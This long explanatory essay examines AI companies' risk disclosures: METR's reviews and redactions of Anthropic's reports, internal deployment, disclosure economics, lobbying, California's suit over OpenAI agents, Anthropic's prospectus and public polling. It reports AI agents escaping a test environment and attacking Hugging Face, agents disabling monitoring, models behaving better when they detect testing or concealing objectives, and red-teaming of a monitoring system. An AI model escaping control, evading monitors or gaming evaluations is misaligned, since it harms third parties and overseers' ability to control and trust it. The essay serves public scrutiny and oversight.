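METR had reached a similar conclusion about the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic based that rating partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are known to be bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

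METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text after the review. In a separate review of the sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) raised a problem that is harder to fix by editing. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, so good results in alignment tests may be weaker evidence of alignment.

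By the autumn, the dispute over automated research had become a dispute about wording. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI progress reaches twice its pace before AI began to speed it up. Its public report in August said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

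METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the judgment was, even though the threshold exists to warn people before it is too late.

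### Good and bad reasons to withhold

In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal more commercially sensitive information than the benefit to the public justified.

The first reason, information hazards, is the easier to defend. Few people would want a company to publish the steps of a biological protocol that its model got right. Security details can be hazardous too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a description of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them.

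Some information, however, becomes less dangerous to publish over time. Once Anthropic had turned the contractors' filters back on, a description of the gap was of little use to an attacker. It could still prompt other developers to check for the same fault, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons for publishing. Companies may therefore be able to delay publishing some details instead of redacting them permanently.

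Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for some omissions, but it can be used to justify many others. For example, a rival could use figures on how a company divides its computing power to infer that a new training run has begun, but the public could use the same figures to judge how quickly the company is automating its own research.

These interests conflicted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Withholding them protects Anthropic's lead, but anyone who worries that AI research is moving too fast also has a safety reason not to teach other companies how to speed it up.

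The redactions matter because the result was so uncertain. As Brinsa recounts, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Estimates from benchmark scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. METR narrowed this range partly with evidence that the public cannot see, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

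Avoiding embarrassment is a bad reason to withhold information, but outsiders will struggle to tell when it is the real one because a company can call almost anything a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators may dislike what they find even if companies publish only summaries, but argue that companies still benefit when others find problems before those problems cause an accident.

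The public can't tell which reason applied to the incident that Anthropic redacted in August. Mythos 5 wrote in its review that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Some arrangements make self-serving redactions harder. For the pilot report, Anthropic showed METR the hidden text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR has also obtained the right to tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether a conclusion depends on it, though readers still can't see the evidence itself.

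Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to go much further and publish as much of their evidence as possible. She worries that people are discussing how to verify companies' safety claims when most are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If the evidence were public, readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Competitors could copy methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

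In a September essay, Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, concedes that secrecy and limited staff will always be obstacles. METR's report on an earlier incident at OpenAI described its methods but left out the prompts. The heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic came out six weeks after the essay.

### Models that only staff use

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August, as the stronger of two successors to Mythos 5. Model 2 had not been through all the tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Yet a misaligned model could do a lot of damage from inside a company, for example by corrupting the next model's training data.

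California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to submit summaries every quarter. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to describe how they have used a model, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what a company must reveal about internal models or what it must make public. They propose a list of questions for developers to answer, some of which appear below.

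| Subject | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that goes to these models; any sudden jump in a field such as hacking |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they run for minutes, hours or days without human steering; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
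| Safeguards | What monitoring exists; whether the company has tried to get a model past its own monitors |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; roughly how many employees have access; what happens after worrying behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A company could tell an auditor at once that an internal model belongs to a new family, and tell the public after a short delay. It would report test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Their definition also covers models available to customers if staff use them for privileged work such as AI research. This is sensible because a model can do more harm with access to a company's training systems than in a customer's chat window.

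The list goes beyond what companies now disclose, but nothing on it is wholly new. Anthropic, for example, had already revealed that staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Outsiders have also found faults through their own tests. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

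METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a single outside assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in it. METR said that, except where noted, none of the information the companies held back was important to its conclusions. A joint report at least covers the same questions for several companies, whereas a developer's own risk report covers whatever questions that developer thought to ask.

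Voluntary commitments can also be thin on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists complaints about the company from its critic Nathan Calvin, including that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the framework leaves necessary flexibility.

### What embedded evaluators can publish

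In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. They would then not have to wait for the company to notice and report a gap like the one in the contractor filters.

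METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company could have blocked the earlier misalignment review, and it can still require narrow redactions to the new assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

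How much the public learns will depend on how narrow the redactions are. The November assessment is an imperfect guide to future redactions, because METR began it in August, before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It does show that a company can let an evaluator publish its verdict and still remove most of the evidence.

Some critics doubt that the arrangement is independent. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably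 have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's reviews appear independent. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in 2026 and reported a miscounted survey answer. But it also agreed with the company's overall rating each time, and outsiders can't fully check that agreement while the evidence remains hidden. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because its access depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing, whereas a bank supervisor can legally demand documents.

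## Why would a company publish bad news about its own product?

One answer from economics is that silence can look worse than bad news. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each analysed a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. Both concluded that if the seller stays silent, a sceptical buyer will assume the worst.

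Suppose three companies have tested their models and got risk scores of 10, 50 and 90, where 90 is the most dangerous. Buyers know the three scores but not which company got which, so they assume each silent company has the average score of all the silent ones. While all three are silent, buyers put each of them at 50. The company with the 10 looks safer if it publishes, so it does. The two silent companies now average 70, so the company with the 50 publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the last company has the 90, and it gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this unravelling.

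Unravelling explains why a company with a middling result would disclose it, but it gives the company with the most dangerous model no positive reason to do so. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have announced several times that a new model was more dangerous than any they had released before.

### How AI differs from the textbook case

In the example, buyers know that every company has tested its model, but AI developers mostly choose for themselves whether to run a test, and outsiders often can't tell whether they did. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. Suppose each company has only an even chance of having tested. Companies that find a risk of 10 or 50 publish it, and companies that find a 90 hide it. Out of every four silent companies, three have not tested and have an average risk of 50, while one is hiding a 90. Buyers should therefore put a silent company's risk at 60. A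 company with a 90 looks safer if it stays silent, so the unravelling stops before it reaches the most dangerous model.

A company that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, because testing and hiding the result would create a record that a court could later obtain.

The theory also assumes that sellers can't lie. Few outsiders can rerun a developer's dangerous-capability evaluations, and even fewer can do so on a version of the model without refusals. If a company with a 90 could claim a 10 without risk, buyers would have no reason to believe anyone's 10. An admission of danger is easier to believe than a reassurance, because most companies have little to gain from making their product sound worse.

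AI developers may benefit commercially from disclosing that a model is dangerous. A model that can break into computer systems can also find the holes in a customer's own software, so that customer would prefer the model that is best at breaking in. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, it offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) describes as a $100 million private-sector coalition for cyber defence. The warning therefore also served to launch the product. Where customers want such capabilities, the company with the most dangerous model may be the first to disclose its risks.

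### Six possible motives

Commentators and the companies themselves have proposed several motives, and most disclosures fit more than one.

| Motive | What it would lead a company to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Publish findings even when they hurt sales, and press governments to act | Warnings that stop once they become expensive |
| Reputation with customers and staff | Build a record of candour and show that safeguards work | Admissions that cost more trust than they earn |
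| Pressure on rivals | Publish policies that others can copy, and urge them to do so | Indifference to whether others follow |
| Protection against liability | Issue broad, early warnings | Specific admissions that a plaintiff could quote |
| Marketing of capability | Announce dangers that imply skill | Admissions of faults that imply none |
| Burdening smaller competitors | Lobby for costly rules that apply to everyone | Support for exemptions for small companies |

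A disclosure is most informative about a company's motives when different motives would lead to different choices. The announcement of Mythos Preview is weak evidence, since a sincere company and a cynical one might both have made it. Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its contractor filters is better evidence, because a misconfigured setting doesn't make a model look clever and the admission gave critics and lawyers something to quote. Either sincerity or a wish to be known for candour would explain that disclosure. These two motives are very hard to separate, because a company that wants people to trust it for years has to behave much as a sincere one would. Telling them apart would require knowing what the company found and chose not to publish.

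When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it had hoped the original would force it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and would get other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also planned to use evidence of dangerous capabilities to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company thinks the first two hopes largely came true. It built its biological classifiers to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

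Anthropic thinks its efforts at persuasion mostly failed. Its test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to make a strong case to outsiders, and federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company still hopes that publicising the gaps between its own safeguards and what it recommends for the industry will raise awareness and lead to better policy. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the policy did spread, as one would expect if Anthropic wanted to put pressure on its rivals. That motive is also commercial, because safeguards cost money and a company that adopts them alone is at a disadvantage until its rivals follow.

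An episode in September 2026 is harder to explain cynically. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so some people suspected a stunt. The website The State of AI considered the suspicion fair, because "doom talk has been good for Anthropic", but found that the specifics did not fit the theory well. US securities law restricts what a company may say in public before an offering, and saying that there is no plan is poor advertising.

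The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doesn't think profit explains it. He argues that the danger comes from a narrow group of systems, agents that run for days with hacking tools and little supervision, and that companies could stop working on them with almost no effect on revenue. He guesses that they continue because they believe in superintelligence as a kind of salvation.

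Anthropic has described its finances quite differently to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is right, Newport underestimates the commercial pressure. The staff could fully believe their warnings while the company had a strong financial reason to keep building.

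### The charge of fearmongering and capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some of its companies, gets rules that serve its own interests. Vice President JD Vance had already suggested in February that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

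Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more specific accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. LeCun told a US senator alarmed by the report that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had long published its models' weights, so LeCun's employer also had a stake in how such models were regulated.

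The strongest version of the charge doesn't require anyone to lie. Evaluations, reports and compliance lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they burden the small company more. Anthropic first published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would cost it little. The largest developers also hold most of the evidence about how dangerous models are, so legislators who want to set a threshold depend on them. Developers of open models face an additional problem. Once they publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw them or filter what people ask, so they could never comply with a rule that required continuing control over use.

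Anthropic's main reply is that the rules it supported exempt small companies. Under California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Smaller companies that train very large models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption. When Dario Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025, he pointed to the revenue limit and said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

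This is a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for a rival whose revenue has just passed $500 million. It also reduces safety, because the more a law exempts small developers, the more it relies on the assumption that only large ones can build something dangerous. Lee and colleagues point out that a trigger based on development cost could limit regulators' attention to expensive models and miss cheaper ones that are just as capable. A revenue limit has the same weakness.

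Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives than what they said about each other. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from models that cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic objected to the first version and asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill.

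OpenAI had by then been publishing warnings about its models for five years, yet when regulation arrived, the company opposed it. That opposition fits better with the suspicion that companies disclose risks to make laws seem unnecessary than with the suspicion that they do it to bring about regulation. Anthropic asked for a weaker law than the one proposed. A company trying to burden its competitors had little reason to do that, nor would one expect it from a company concerned only about the danger.

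The two companies then moved further apart. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that fights state regulation, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The wider industry resisted even mild rules. Lee and colleagues recount that in May 2026 Silicon Valley's objections, passed on by Sacks, stopped a presidential order on sharing models with the government before release, although compliance was voluntary and the order carried no penalties.

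Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on AI chip exports to China best fits the charge of regulatory capture. The controls would slow Chinese competitors, including the makers of widely used open models. Anthropic says its reason is national security, and we can't tell from the lobbying record whether the commercial benefit also matters to it. Sacks's charge looks weak when applied to SB 53. That law also hasn't borne out LeCun's fear that open models would become illegal, because a large developer can publish a framework and still release its weights.

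### Lost sales and silent rivals

Warnings can directly reduce sales if the government believes them. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, mainly on security grounds. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these companies and the government, which Anthropic denied.

Disclosure also carries a political risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The filing also warned that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, but that dispute was caused by Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for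 mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, not by disclosure.

A rival that publishes nothing avoids these drawbacks and can still read what the others have found. If customers and officials assume the silent company's risks are average, it does better than one that disclosed its risks. OpenAI made a similar complaint when California sued it in November 2026. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

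### California's suit against OpenAI

The suit concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Within two weeks, fifteen state attorneys general had told it to preserve all related materials, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama opened an investigation in August, after OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

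California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. He wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the practices he objects to, and impose fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta writes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he uses those warnings to argue that the company knew of the danger and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He cites OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring as evidence of deception. Much of the remaining evidence comes from what OpenAI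 disclosed after the attack. Boone notes that Bonta cites an October report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and research published a month later on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet, since it learned of it from Hugging Face. The deception claim depends on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it allegedly did, so a more modest promise would have protected the company better than silence. Bonta also objects that OpenAI has told him too little, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Vinyas (2026) compares the state lawsuits in *Vinyas's Shortform* and finds that most of the other states accuse OpenAI of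 hiding such incidents from its users. Bonta's allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with his office.

Public statements are convenient evidence because a state can get them without a subpoena. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, largely over harm to ChatGPT users. Its Attorney General alleged the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and nearly everything else only upon information and belief, a weaker basis.

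The new transparency laws add to the risk, because SB 53 now holds large developers to their published frameworks, and a promise that began as voluntary can become a legal duty. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Such duties give companies a reason to write vague promises, and perhaps to hesitate before rating a model high-risk as a precaution.

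New York's RAISE Act requires developers to give regulators confidential risk summaries, usually every three months, and to publish a report for each model. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that these summaries must not be materially false or misleading. A developer that describes the same risk to officials and the public now has to worry about any difference between the two accounts.

Protection against liability is a poor explanation for the most detailed disclosures. A company with that motive would publish broad warnings about what AI might do and avoid specific admissions about what its own models had done.

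### Anthropic as a listed company

Securities law encourages companies to warn broadly about risks. To sell shares to the public, a company must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) explains that the form must include a section on risk factors and any material information needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or omission in the filing without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

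Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. The S-1's risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length isn't strong evidence of candour, because a company that leaves out a risk may be held liable later, while one that lists too many loses very little.

Some of the content is still unusual. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company may become less able to measure its models' alignment because they have got better at concealing their objectives. The company also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable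 to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The filing also covers the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already published these voluntarily, but it had less choice about including them in a prospectus. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. A listed developer whose model has broken into someone else's system therefore takes a legal risk if it says only that a model could do so.

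Securities law protects investors, however, so harm to everyone else matters only so far as it affects the value of the shares. Before the filing, The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The company did mention the danger to humanity, but Mowshowitz finds that it did so briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thinks it was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played the danger down quite a lot. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus on the risks to the public.

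These duties continue after the sale, because a listed company must update investors in regular reports. A voluntary risk report can now also move the share price. If Anthropic raises a risk rating, people who bought shares the week before may ask when it first knew about the risk, so its lawyers have a new reason to review every sentence of the report. The threat of such questions also makes it riskier to withhold a finding that investors would care about.

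Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to demand better news. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders can therefore publish something that hurts the share price without fear of losing a vote. They still need investors to raise more money, and Mills notes that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. OpenAI, which Insurance Journal described in August as also heading for a listing, will have to tell its investors about the state lawsuits.

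## Do disclosures change what the public and lawmakers believe?

Most Americans already wanted the government to do more about AI before the most dramatic disclosures of 2026, so public worry afterwards doesn't show that the disclosures changed anyone's mind. Researchers get better evidence by asking the same question before and after a disclosure, especially if they ask the same people, although other news in between may explain any change. They can rule out that explanation with an experiment, in which they show a message to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. But they usually measure the effect within minutes, on people who are paying closer attention than they would at home. In most polls on AI risk, pollsters use neither method and ask their questions only once.

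### Before and after Mythos Preview

The best before-and-after comparison covers April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Before the announcement, between 17 February and 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US adults for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). It found that 65% of respondents, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

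The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked again between 16 June and 19 July. Of the 1,320 people who answered, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sets of answers.

| Answer | Feb–March | June–July | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has regulated AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government has regulated AI too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
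| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The survey found no significant change in views on regulation or on AI's overall impact, though it was able to detect a large shift in opinion, as it did on data centres. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also barely changed, from 78% to 76%, so there is no sign that the Mythos announcement reached people who had been ignoring the subject.

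A small effect is still quite possible. When the centre compared each person's two answers, the share wanting more regulation rose by 3.4 points, with a range from −0.3 to +7.1. The centre also didn't ask about hacking, weapons or loss of control, so someone could have learned in April that an AI model can break into well-defended computers and still have given the same answers as before.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, people who had heard more about AI were not more optimistic about it than people who had heard less but used it as much. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54% of people who never used AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Personal experience may shape people's views of AI more than news does, although people who already like AI are also more likely to use it.

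The second Annenberg survey ended two days before OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, but Quinnipiac University polled people both before and after the announcement. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, 55% of 1,397 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. By the end of September, when the public had also heard about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a second Quinnipiac University Poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53%. The share expecting more harm than good therefore rose by 11 percentage points in the year before Mythos and did not rise further in the six months after.

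However, the question is about daily life, so someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may still expect it to help with everyday tasks such as shopping.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, covers a longer period. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. By this measure, the public was about as worried in 2026, after three years of system cards and safety frameworks, as it was in 2023.

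The latest rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. In the same survey, 79% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park (2026) also link young people's growing concern to jobs in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Because the change was concentrated among people starting their careers, fear of unemployment seems a more plausible explanation than fear of biological weapons.

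Opinion has also split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that, in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had reversed, to 44% and 56%, while overall confidence was still 46%. Both groups could read the same disclosures, so partisan politics probably explains much of the difference.

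### Polls taken once, and who paid for them

The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Many questions paired each option with the best objection to it, which makes it harder for people to simply agree with whatever they read. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

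That consistency makes it unlikely that the majority for oversight depends on one slanted question. But the institute drew its sample from online panels that anyone can join. It found that only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic group and those over 65 the least. The questions differ, but the sampling method and the reversal by age are both reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution.

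The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sponsored Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, and has a similar stake in the results. Such a sponsor can still get honest answers, but it chooses which questions to ask and which results to headline.

The polling company Verasight funded its own survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) found that 89% wanted a law requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. But 43% thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI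 companies were trying to give themselves more power.

Publishing alarming results has not clearly made the public trust Anthropic to judge them. In a Verasight poll, 30% of respondents trusted the government more to determine whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% were not familiar enough with the dispute between the two to have an opinion. The dispute had been in the news for months by then, which suggests that few people know what is in a system card.

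Verasight also ran a small experiment on whether support for a policy depends on who proposes it. It described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a randomly chosen group of respondents that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) reports that support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%. People may likewise judge a warning about AI partly by what they already think of the company or person who gives it.

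### A resignation and a risk report

On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported more than 110 million views within days. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, citing Bloomberg, soon reported 150 million. X counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, so fewer people read it than those figures suggest, but its readership was still much larger than the likely audience for the 186-page Risk Report that Anthropic had published weeks earlier.

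Others had made Coxon's argument before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger, and in July 2026 about 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The Next Web concludes that the size of the reaction and the seniority of the people who agreed were new.

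Agreement from inside the company probably mattered a lot. Companies can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but Evan Hubinger still led Anthropic's alignment science team when he wrote that Coxon was right. Axios wrote that his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

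Coxon also said he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up shares is good evidence that a person is sincere, but not that he is right.

The two warnings also differed in content. Anthropic's Risk Report assessed existing models and rated the risk from misalignment as low. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered whatever AI companies might build in the next decade, so the two judgements could both be correct. But a rating of "low" gives newspapers little to report, while most people can immediately compare a one-in-ten chance of death with other risks they take. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving passengers those odds for the next generation of aircraft. Researchers often use such a number to express deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people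 outside the labs heard it as an alarm.

Timing also helped. Days earlier, OpenAI's leaders had said AI was entering a frightening phase, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Nobody randomly assigned people to read the post or the report, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

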